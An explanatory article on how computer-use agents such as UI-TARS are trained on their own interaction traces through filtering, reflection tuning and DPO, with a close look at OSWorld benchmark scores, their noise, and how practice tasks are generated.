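# Training computer-use agents on their own interaction traces, and the open problem of lifelong learning

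## Computer-use agents and what it means to learn from their own traces

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes through a command line. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to file an expense claim, and the agent carries it out in the computer's applications. Developers can improve the agent in rounds. In each round, they let it attempt tasks on a running computer, record each attempt as a trace (also called a trajectory), discard the poor traces and train the model on the rest. It remains an open problem whether an agent could keep learning this way from its everyday work, finding gaps in its abilities itself and needing little human help. Researchers call this lifelong learning.

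The terminology varies. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "GUI agent" (for graphical user interface) only for systems that work through the visible screen. Its broader term, "computer-using agent", also covers systems that send commands directly to a program. The screen matters because much business software, especially older systems in finance and healthcare, can be operated only through it.

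### The agent's cycle

A computer-use agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, writes a short piece of reasoning, issues an action, and receives the next screenshot. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that works this way, taking only screenshots and text as input. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to bookmark a web page but closes it by mistake. As part of a complete task, the example might run as follows.

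| Step | Screen | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The page is open in a browser | The star beside the address bar adds a bookmark | Click, which lands on the close button |
| 2 | The page has gone | The last click closed the page, so reopen it first | Press the shortcut that reopens a closed tab |
| 3 | The page is back | Try the star again | Click on the star |
| 4 | A small window confirms the bookmark | Nothing remains to do | Finish |

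In a compact form of the notation that Qin and colleagues use, a trace of this kind is

$$\left(x,\ (o_i, t_i, a_i)_{i=1}^{n}\right)$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $n$ is the number of steps, $o_i$ is the observation (the screenshot) at step $i$, $t_i$ is the reasoning or "thought", and $a_i$ is the action. The bookmark task gives a trace with $n = 4$. One attempt is a rollout, and one rollout produces one trace. The model itself, regarded as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation, is the policy.

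The agent chooses its actions from a fixed list. In UI-TARS, it can click, drag, scroll, type, wait, declare the task finished, or call the user, for instance when a site requires a login. On desktop machines, it can also use keyboard shortcuts, double clicks and right clicks. More recent agents often combine screen actions with shell commands, which can work much better than using either alone. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its agent on WeaveBench, a benchmark of tasks that call for both. The agent scored 6.6 with screen actions alone, 11.5 with shell commands alone and 43.9 with both.

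At each step, UI-TARS receives the text of all earlier thoughts and actions in the trace, but only the current screenshot and the five before it, because screenshots take up a lot of the input a model can process at once. The agent can therefore use a number that last appeared on the screen ten steps ago only if it wrote the number down in its thoughts.

The screen also shows only part of the computer's state. Files, databases and network connections can change without any visible sign, and a trace of screenshots will miss those changes. Yu and colleagues therefore define a task as an instruction, an environment and a verifier, which is a program that checks the computer's state to determine whether the agent did the task. For the bookmark, a verifier could open the browser's bookmark file and look for the address. The researchers also add a last observation to the trace to record the effect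 of the final action.

### The shortage of training data

Language models learned to write from text that people had already produced for other reasons. There is no comparable collection of data on how people use software, because they rarely record how they work through a task on a computer, and hardly ever in a standard format. Qin and colleagues pooled seven public datasets and got about 145,000 traces from phones, 6,400 from websites and none from desktop computers. The phone traces averaged 9.6 steps and the web traces 7.1.

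Data for finding a button on a screen is far easier to obtain, since a program can extract the position and label of each element. The same team's public sources for that skill held more than 18 million elements, but they didn't show which buttons to press, in which order, or what to do when the screen changes. The team built a recording tool and had annotators carry out tasks on PCs, producing traces that averaged 14.9 steps. The recordings contained the clicks but not the reasons for them, so the team had to add the reasoning afterwards. Nearly two years later, Yu and colleagues still consider human recording too expensive, and too narrow in the applications it covers, to supply training data on a large scale.

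Demonstrations have another defect, which more money would not automatically fix. Annotators try to make every action correct, so most existing datasets contain what Qin and colleagues call "idealized, error-free trajectories". A model trained only on these has no example of step 2 in the bookmark task. It may click an unresponsive button repeatedly because no demonstrator had to deal with one.

Hu and colleagues cite a standard result that if a model trained to imitate demonstrations errs with a small fixed probability at each step, its total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task could quadruple the error. This happens because one wrong click can bring up a screen that the demonstrations never covered, where the model is more likely to make another mistake. Demonstrations can also become outdated when developers redesign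 the interface.

An agent's own attempts supply some of what is missing. Collecting them takes computing time instead of annotators' hours, and they contain the screens that this particular model reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. But while human demonstrations are presumed correct, the developer has to find out which of the agent's attempts worked and which steps in them are worth copying.

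### Three ways to train on a trace

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen examples by making each thought and action in them more probable in the situation where it occurred. The examples may come from people, from a stronger "teacher" model, or from the agent itself. When they come from the agent, developers often use rejection sampling, in which they sample several attempts at a task and train only on those that pass a check. Because SFT imitates its examples, it makes little use of failed attempts.

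Preference training uses the failures by pairing worse actions with better ones. In the bookmark task, a pair would be the click on the star and the click on the close button, both from the situation in step 1. Training makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate model to assign scores but does need a person or an automated system to label the better action.

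In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to repeat what it did. The reward is often a single number at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is easy to compute but hard to learn from, because it doesn't separate useful actions from mistakes. The bookmark attempt succeeded, so a simple scheme would reward all four steps, including the mistaken click. Hu and colleagues say typical traces have 50 to 200 steps, and at that length, working out which actions led to the reward is a serious problem. However, RL can find ways to complete a task that no demonstrator used, some of them shorter.

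Data is on-policy when the model being trained produced it. Human demonstrations and a teacher model's traces are off-policy. An agent's own traces start out on-policy but gradually become off-policy, because after a few updates the model no longer behaves like the version that produced them. Any of the three methods can use an agent's own traces, so "learning from its own traces" describes the source of the data but not the training method.

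### What "online" can mean

Researchers describe much of this work as "online" learning. Hu and colleagues use the word for any learning through live interaction rather than from a fixed dataset. Qin and colleagues use it for testing in simulated environments, collecting traces on virtual PCs, and deployment. A mistake can do much more harm in some of these situations than in others, so it helps to distinguish three settings.

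A sandbox is a virtual machine or isolated browser that its operator can reset after each attempt. Yu and colleagues start each attempt from a disk image that the agent cannot alter, with a temporary layer on top that holds the agent's changes. Discarding that layer undoes anything the agent deleted or broke. Their system can run more than 2,000 machines at once. During RL, their agent tries each task eight times and the training compares the results. This comparison makes sense only because all eight attempts can begin from the same state.

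Live public websites offer more realism, but researchers cannot reset them. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) notes that layouts drift, sites block automated visitors, and nobody can reproduce an account's history. Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites for their benchmark to avoid these problems. Some teams do work with live sites. Hu and colleagues cite Agent Q, a system that used search to find successful paths and then trained on them with DPO. It raised a Llama model's success rate on real booking sites such as OpenTable from 18.6% to 81.7%.

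In real use, an agent works for actual users on their own accounts and machines, where an accidental deletion or unwanted purchase may be impossible to undo. There is usually no verifier either, since nobody writes a checking program for a one-time request. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers confine trial and error to resettable or low-consequence settings. For risky work, they recommend training from recorded data and adding rule-based checks before any live deployment. Most published results come from sandboxes and live public websites, so a report that an agent "improves online" is seldom about real use.

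### Four stages of development

Qin and colleagues divide the development of these agents into four stages, according to how much work people have to do.

Rule-based agents, such as some office automation tools, match an instruction to a predefined rule and repeat a scripted procedure. They don't learn from experience, so a person has to rewrite the script whenever the workflow changes.

Agent frameworks surround a general model such as GPT-4o with prompts, memory stores and other modules. They handle a much wider range of tasks, but the knowledge of how to do them is mainly in prompts and code that developers maintain by hand, and new experience rarely changes the model's weights.

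Native agent models combine perception, reasoning, memory and action in a single model that learns workflows from data. UI-TARS is one example, and Qin and colleagues also count Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and several open models. Developers can in principle keep training such a model on new interactions, but they still need people to label data and guide the training. For UI-TARS, annotators refined the tasks and inspected some of the traces.

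In January 2025, Qin and colleagues described the last stage, the active and lifelong agent, as a future prospect. Such an agent would propose its own tasks, carry them out, judge the outcomes and reward itself accordingly. It would identify what it cannot do and practise it. It would also have to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new skills causes a large loss of earlier ones.

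The history does not fit this scheme neatly. Qin and colleagues list World of Bits, a 2017 system, among the rule-based agents, while Hu and colleagues cite it as an early example of learning by trial and error. By Hu and colleagues' account, researchers were already training agents with RL in small artificial web pages between 2015 and 2022. Those agents overfitted to particular layouts and could not follow complex instructions. After 2023, multimodal language models added enough general knowledge of screens and language for practice to be useful more widely.

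### OSWorld and its successors

Most of the scores in this field come from the OSWorld family of benchmarks. *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) introduced 369 tasks in real desktop applications, each with a reproducible starting state and a checking script. Testers often leave out the eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. The script checks only the final state of the machine, so an agent loses nothing by taking a strange route, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. In about 8% of the tasks, the right response is to report that the request is impossible. Each task begins on a freshly prepared machine, so a score measures what an agent can do at a given moment, not whether it improves with use.

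The best model in the original tests completed about 12% of the tasks. In January 2025, UI-TARS reached 24.6% with a limit of 50 steps, compared with 22.0% for Claude. XLANG Lab, the group behind the benchmark, released a revised version in July 2025 after users had reported about 300 problems (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). The task instructions have continued to change, and Epoch AI considers the value of comparisons over time uncertain.

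Even so, scores have clearly risen. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) compiled the companies' own figures for OSWorld-Verified: 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yu and colleagues, who reran most of their comparison models under one protocol, report 86.3 for Claude Opus 5, 84.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, by the Hangzhou reporter 赵 (2026), reports a higher score of 90.2% for an agent from the Zhejiang company Shizai Intelligence. The agent also led the ranking for agent frameworks, the kind of system that Qin and colleagues expected native models to replace.

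Differences of two or three points at this level mean little. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld, about three points below the figure from Yu and colleagues. Dong's own benchmark divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and scores progress through them. Opus 5 scored 75.7% on that measure. Developers can use the subgoal results to see where an attempt went wrong, which they can't tell from a single pass or fail.

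OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a much harder test. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial, tracing an order through email and bank records, and responding to a new message that arrives halfway through. The agent can ask a simulated user questions.

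Each task in the benchmark has 27.25 checkpoints on average. The benchmark has two metrics, and reports often quote only one. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks with a perfect final score, and partial accuracy as the average score over all 108 tasks. At launch, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary accuracy of 20.6% and a partial accuracy of 54.8%. The November 2026 table from Yu and colleagues gives average scores, so their 64.2 for Claude Opus 5 is comparable to the 54.8%, not the 20.6%.

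Later results come from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark and keeps the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, and from Steel.dev, which tracks scores that companies publish. The newest figures, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are for a successor version, OSWorld 2.1.

| Model | Version of the test | Fully completed | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, at launch | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
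| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | not given | 64.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, offline subset | not given | 72.6% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline set | not given | 89.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline set | not given | 87.2% | Anthropic |
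| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline set | not given | 81.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline set | not given | 79.5% | Anthropic |

The rows can't be read as a single ranking because the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in tasks and grading, and companies choose their own subsets, step limits and tools. Scores for Opus 5 range from 64.2% to 77.67%, and Snorkel AI also lists a run of the same model at the same effort setting that completed only 31.43% of tasks. Still, the best rate of full completion has roughly doubled since June.

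Yuan and colleagues found that the models available at launch had little trouble clicking and typing. Instead, the agents dropped constraints from the instruction, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they could have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent under 7% of their effort on detecting and repairing their own errors, a behaviour that error-free demonstrations cannot teach.

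## One round of the loop as UI-TARS ran it

The UI-TARS paper of January 2025 describes each step of a full cycle of practice, filtering and retraining. Its scores are long out of date, but the cycle is still a useful model for later systems, which often differ in who or what carries out each step.

Qin and colleagues started from Qwen-2-VL, an open vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text), and trained it on about 50 billion tokens of screenshots, tutorials and recorded tasks. The team added the missing reasoning to the annotators' recordings in two ways. First, they showed a vision-language model the situation and the annotator's action and asked it for the reason, a technique from *ReAct Meets ActRe* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Because a reason written with the action already known may match it only by coincidence, the second way was to apply rejection sampling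 to single steps. An early version of UI-TARS proposed several thoughts and actions for a screen without seeing the annotator's choice, and the team kept a thought only if it led to the same action.

### Collecting and filtering the traces

Round $n$ starts with a set of instructions $\mathcal{I}_n$, some written by people and some by models. The current model $M_n$ attempts them on hundreds of virtual PCs. The raw traces from these attempts, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{raw},n}$, then go through three checks.

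1. Simple rules remove traces with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that change nothing on the screen.
2. A vision-language model gives each remaining trace a quality score, and the team drops those below a threshold.
3. Annotators inspect part of what is left. When they find a mistake, they cut the trace at that point and keep only the valid steps before it.

Suppose an agent needs 12 steps to recolour a slide and picks the wrong colour at step 9. A pass-or-fail check would reject the whole trace, but an annotator who cuts it at the error keeps the first eight steps. These fragments all come from the beginnings of tasks, so they contain no examples of finishing a job or checking the result. The paper doesn't report the threshold or the share of traces that passed each check, and a model that scores traces also makes errors.

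Three formulas summarise the round:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{filtered},n} = \text{Filter}(\mathcal{T}_{\text{raw},n},\ \mathcal{I}_n)$$

$$M_{n+1} = \text{FineTune}(M_n,\ \mathcal{T}_{\text{filtered},n})$$

$$\mathcal{I}_{n+1} = \text{HumanRefine}(\mathcal{I}_n,\ \mathcal{T}_{\text{filtered},n})$$

The filter needs the instructions as well as the traces, because the same clicks may be right for one request and wrong for another. Fine-tuning then turns the current model into $M_{n+1}$. Annotators revise the instructions or add new ones, and the next round starts with $M_{n+1}$. Each round uses the latest model to generate traces, so the traces are on-policy. Both Filter and HumanRefine include human work, and Qin and colleagues describe the process as "semi-automated".

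### Teaching the agent to recover

Filtering removes most mistakes from the training data, which leaves the model as unprepared for them as error-free demonstrations do. Qin and colleagues tackled this with what they call reflection tuning. Annotators take a trace that UI-TARS produced, find the step $\tau$ at which it went wrong, and write a better thought and action for that step, $t^*_\tau$ and $a^*_\tau$. The original and the correction form an error-correction pair:

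$$\mathcal{T}_- = \big(x,\ (o_1,t_1,a_1),\ \ldots,\ (o_\tau, t_\tau, a_\tau)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{T}_+ = \big(x,\ (o_1,t_1,a_1),\ \ldots,\ (o_\tau, t^*_\tau, a^*_\tau)\big)$$

The annotators then suppose that the mistake has already happened and write the best next step from there. The new thought has to acknowledge the mistake, and the new action has to get the task back on track. This gives a post-reflection pair. Both traces share a history $h$, which runs from the instruction up to and including the wrong action at step $\tau$, and they differ only in the response to it:

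$$\mathcal{T}_- = \big(h,\ (o_{\tau+1}, t_{\tau+1}, a_{\tau+1})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{T}_+ = \big(h,\ (o_{\tau+1}, t^*_{\tau+1}, a^*_{\tau+1})\big)$$

For the agent that closed a page when it meant to bookmark it, the pairs might look like this.

| Pair | Situation | Rejected action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | The page is open | Click on the close button | Click on the star |
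| Post-reflection | The agent has just closed the page | Click where the star used to be | Reopen the closed page, so as to try the star again |

Qin and colleagues used the preferred traces $\mathcal{T}_+$ for supervised fine-tuning, but only the corrected steps carried the training loss. For a post-reflection trace, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta\big(t^*_{\tau+1}, a^*_{\tau+1} \mid x,\ \ldots,\ (o_\tau, t_\tau, a_\tau),\ o_{\tau+1}\big)$$

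where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns with its current weights $\theta$. The mistaken click appears to the right of the bar, as part of the situation. The model reads it, but training does not make it more likely. If the click carried a loss too, the same example would teach the agent to close pages in order to reopen them.

### The preference stage

For the last stage of training, Qin and colleagues turned to DPO, which uses both halves of each pair.

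The method assumes that each action $a$ in a situation $s$ has some reward $r(s,a)$, a number for how good it is. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the rewards of two actions into the probability that a judge prefers the correction $a'$ to the original $a$:

$$P(a' \succ a \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a')}}{e^{r(s,a')} + e^{r(s,a)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a') - r(s,a)\big)$$

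Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters.

Developers used to train a separate model to estimate $r$, and then apply reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the policy $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance between their probabilities. The penalty is there because the reward estimates are only reliable for behaviour similar to the behaviour that people judged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

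$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

The quantity $Z(s)$ is a sum over every possible output, which is too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both actions in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss that Qin and colleagues used:

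$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(a'_\tau) - \beta\,\rho(a_\tau)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(a) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_\tau)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s_\tau)}$$

- $s_\tau$ is the situation at the step in question: the instruction, the history and the current screen.
- $a'_\tau$ is the annotator's correction and $a_\tau$ is the agent's own action.
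- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, which serves as the reference.
- $\rho(a)$ shows how far training has changed the probability of action $a$. It is positive if the probability has risen and negative if it has fallen.
- $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to the old one.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all steps that have a correction.

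Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SFT model gives the star a probability of 0.3 and the close button 0.5. At the start of DPO the two models are identical, so $\rho$ is 0 for both actions and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training then moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2. The star's probability has doubled and the close button's has fallen to two fifths of what it was, so the difference between the two values of $\rho$ is $\log 5$, or about 1.61. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.62 and can still fall much further. With $\beta = 1$, it is already down to 0.18. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes the loss small after a smaller change in the probabilities, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

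Rafailov and colleagues also found that the loss raises the probability of the preferred action, lowers that of the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When they removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

Because the loss depends only on a difference, it can fall even when the preferred action becomes less likely, provided the rejected action's probability falls more. In the bookmark example, probabilities of 0.2 for the star and 0.1 for the close button would also reduce the loss, though the agent would be less likely to click the star than before. An ordinary SFT term counteracts this by rewarding the preferred action directly. *AutoWebGLM* (2024), a web agent trained by DPO on mistakes it had sampled itself, added such a term to stabilise training, but the UI-TARS formula doesn't include one.

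### What the scores measure

The final UI-TARS models went through three training phases. The first used all the team's data except the reflection examples. The second used selected high-quality data, including reflection examples, and produced UI-TARS-SFT. The third trained UI-TARS-SFT with DPO on the annotated pairs to produce UI-TARS-DPO. Each OSWorld score below is an average of three runs.

| Model | Step limit | After SFT | After DPO | Gain |
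|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 15 | 17.7 | 18.7 | 1.0 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 15 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 50 | not given | 24.6 | not given |

The gains measure only what the preference stage added, not the full benefit of learning from the agent's own traces, because the SFT models had already trained on filtered traces from the practice rounds and on the annotators' corrected steps. The rise from 22.7 to 24.6 came from giving the same model more steps.

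The paper does not show how much the practice rounds improved UI-TARS. It mentions "multiple rounds" but gives no score for $M_1$, $M_2$ or any later model, and it includes no version trained only on human recordings. The one ablation (a test that removes a component to see what it contributes) compares the agent with and without written reasoning.

Qin and colleagues attribute the DPO gain to the rejected actions, which they say help the model tell good actions from poor ones. This is plausible, but DPO also gave the model extra training. A fair control would have trained the SFT model for the same length of time on the preferred actions alone. The choice of benchmark also favours the method. The team evaluated the DPO models only on OSWorld, which they say "benefits most" from this phase, and reported SFT models on the other benchmarks.

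Qin and colleagues counted a trace as declaring the task impossible if the agent called the user or had not declared the task finished by the end. An agent that runs out of steps on one of OSWorld's impossible tasks therefore gets the point. Such tasks make up about 8% of the benchmark, which is a lot when total scores are around 20%. Training could therefore also have moved the score just by changing how often the agent finished within 15 steps.

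### Whether the gains exceed the noise

With 369 tasks, a gain of 1.0 points is about four tasks and a gain of 3.9 points is about fourteen. Chance can affect these gains, because an agent may fail a task it completed in the previous run, and a different selection of tasks might have favoured the other model.

For a pass-or-fail benchmark, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score as

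$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ the number of tasks. With a success rate near 20% on 369 tasks, this is about 2.1 points. If the SFT and DPO models had attempted separate sets of tasks, once each, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3 points, and a gain of 3.9 could easily be luck.

But both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when the results are compared task by task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of such a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score, here 2.1 points with one run per task. Averaging three runs reduces only the noise from chance differences between runs. If that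 were the only noise, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points.

If OSWorld follows Wang's rule of thumb, the 72B model's gain is between about 1.9 and 3.2 standard errors, so it is probably real by the usual threshold of two. The 7B model's gain is less than one standard error, too small to distinguish from no gain. A proper paired test would need the result for each task, but the paper gives only averages.

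Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured run-to-run variation directly in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, running UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a later model in the series, three times on each OSWorld task. The model succeeded in 25.3% of runs but completed only 15.2% of the tasks all three times. These figures imply that it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 15% to 30% of the tasks. If the original models were equally erratic, this variation alone would give the difference between two three-run averages a standard error of about 1.0 to 1.4 points. Lucky runs would then be unlikely to explain a gain of 3.9 points, but could easily explain a gain of 1.0.

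The same experiments suggest how much the test settings matter. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from UI-TARS-1.5-7B's choice of words and actions, its average rose from 25.3% to 29.0% without any training, almost as much as the 72B model gained from DPO. The same change lowered a Qwen model's score from 32.9% to 29.3%, so it does not help every model. None of these calculations accounts for chance variation in training, since the paper reports only one trained model of each size and type.

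### Earlier systems that trained on their own attempts

The basic loop is older than language-model agents. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. A fast neural network, the "apprentice", plays against itself. A slower search program, the "expert", takes positions from those games and calculates better moves, which the apprentice then learns to imitate. The search uses the improved apprentice to decide which moves to explore, so the expert also becomes stronger. The resulting player defeated MoHex 1.0, then the most recent Olympiad winner available to the public.

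In reflection tuning, the annotator acts as the expert, supplying better actions for screens the agent reached by itself. Unlike the Hex program's search, the annotator does not improve as the agent does, so the procedure is more like DAgger, an earlier method in which a fixed expert labels situations the learner encounters. In a preliminary experiment, Anthony and colleagues used DAgger to train the apprentice on three extra batches of 100,000 positions from its own play. The apprentice became 120 Elo points stronger, enough to win about two games in three against its earlier version.

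In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to reasoning in language models. Their model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. They restarted from the original model in each round of training to avoid overfitting, whereas the UI-TARS formula continues from $M_n$.

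They also found that the loop stalls. A model that trains only on its successes learns nothing from the questions it cannot answer, so it stops improving when it stops solving new ones. To address this, they gave the model the correct answer and had it work out the reasoning, much as the UI-TARS team later did with the annotators' clicks. An open-ended computer task has no answer key, so in UI-TARS the annotators supplied the missing step.

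In 2024, two teams working on agents published round-by-round scores, which the UI-TARS paper lacks. Yang and colleagues trained a model on tasks in AlfWorld, a simulated household described in text, where the environment itself reports success. On 134 unseen tasks, the scores after successive rounds were 86%, 94%, 96% and 95%. Nearly all the improvement came between the first two rounds, but the team also began adding newly explored traces and contrasting failures with successes at that point, so repetition alone may not explain the gain. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded in 49% of single attempts, about the same as an average person. The team's higher figure of 54.8% counts a task as solved if the agent from any of the four rounds solved it.

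Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks*, had no reliable check for filtering traces. Their agent attempted each of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, once, and they discarded every trace that contained an error or in which the model gave up. Only 58 traces remained, fewer than half of them successful. Training on steps from these traces still raised the score from 7.14% to 8.87%, and adding invented tasks raised it to 9.36%.

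A second round on the first mixture gave 8.37%. The half-point drop is only four tasks and may be noise, but Patel and colleagues also found a likely cause. The second round produced more examples, and a higher proportion of them were failures. All of these scores are low, and an agent that always answers "not applicable" gets 4.68% on the same benchmark.

*Agent Q* (2024) separates the effects of imitation and preference training more clearly than the UI-TARS results do. On OpenTable, fine-tuning on selected attempts raised the success rate from 18.6% to about 67%. DPO on whole traces, labelled only by their final outcome, added 4.6 points to reach 71.8%. The full method, which used search and a model's feedback to compare individual steps, reached 81.7%. On this site at least, imitating good attempts accounted for most of the improvement, and preferences between single steps helped more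 than preferences between whole traces. Reflection tuning also compares single steps, but people find the better step instead of a search program.

*WebGym* (2026) tests the practice loop without a preference stage. Its web agent, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, repeatedly attempts tasks and trains only on its successful traces. The agent's success rate on the test tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. Separate training runs could start far apart but converged after about 24,000 traces.

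## Choosing the tasks the agent practises on

An agent's traces depend on the instructions it receives. People helped write and revise the instructions for UI-TARS. Later systems automate more of this work, because an agent running on hundreds of machines gets through tasks much faster than people can write them.

A practice task needs an instruction, a starting state (such as a spreadsheet with plausible figures in it) and a way to check the result. A task may be impossible because the program lacks the function it asks for, or so trivial that the agent learns nothing. It may also repeat an earlier task in other words, or ask for something nobody can check, such as making a slide "look better". How often each problem arises depends on where the tasks come from.

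| Source | What it covers | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| People write the tasks | A few applications, with carefully prepared files and checks | Too few tasks, so the agent overfits to them |
| A model writes them from screenshots | Whatever the opening screen suggests | Impossible tasks, and tasks too similar to one another |
| A model writes them after exploring the application | Functions the agent has found | Repetition, and gaps where the agent never looked |
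| Users' requests | Work that people want done | No checker, missing context, and no way to reset and retry |

### Four sources of tasks

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) estimates that an expert needs hours to write one task with its starting state and checker. According to *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026), the developer has to create the files, fill in the browser history, emails or calendar, and make sure that everything is consistent and reproducible.

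In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o instead of a person to write the tasks. They gave it a screenshot of a random starting state and some example tasks, and asked for ten new tasks at a time to encourage variety. This produced more than 4,000 tasks for an Ubuntu desktop, and the team used 725 of them for training. In a smaller experiment with Chrome, Thunderbird and the VLC media player, the agent trained this way scored 27.2%. It scored 24.1% when GPT-4o wrote one task at a time, and 22.3% when GPT-4o saw no examples. The method therefore still depends on examples that somebody has to supply, despite being described as "zero human cost".

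A screenshot doesn't show everything a program can do, so a model that writes tasks from one will sometimes propose impossible tasks. ZeroGUI also includes impossible tasks on purpose, to teach the agent to report them. When these were left out of training, the agent's score on the impossible test tasks in the three applications fell from 41.3% to 22.1%.

Practice on the generated tasks raised the 7B UI-TARS model's overall OSWorld score only from 17.7% to 18.2%, which is within the noise. Its score on feasible tasks rose from 11.3% to 14.7%. Together, these figures imply that its score on the 30 impossible tasks fell from about 90% to about 58%, so the agent got worse at recognising tasks it couldn't complete. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model giving the rewards knew too little about the software, and that wrongly rewarded attempts made the agent overconfident. A second stage raised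 the overall score to 20.2%, but the agent practised on OSWorld's own test tasks in that stage, with a model judging its attempts, so the score doesn't measure how well it would handle new tasks.

Users' own requests would best match real needs, but repeated practice requires a way to check results and reset the environment, which real use lacks. Developers have therefore mostly drawn on real use indirectly. For example, Wang and colleagues used occupational data and software-use figures from the Anthropic Economic Index to decide which web applications to imitate, but models wrote the tasks.

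### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

Both ZeroGUI and ACuRL, a system described below, train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this form of RL, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the training compares each attempt with the others. If attempt $i$ receives reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

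where $G$ is the number of attempts. A positive advantage makes the attempt's actions more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. When all the attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the task provides no signal.

If the agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is $1 - 0.98^8$, or about 15%, so the computing time spent on such tasks is wasted in 85% of cases. A task the agent solves 98% of the time is just as wasteful, because eight attempts will usually include no failure to compare with the successes. In general, the chance of getting both outcomes is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the success rate.

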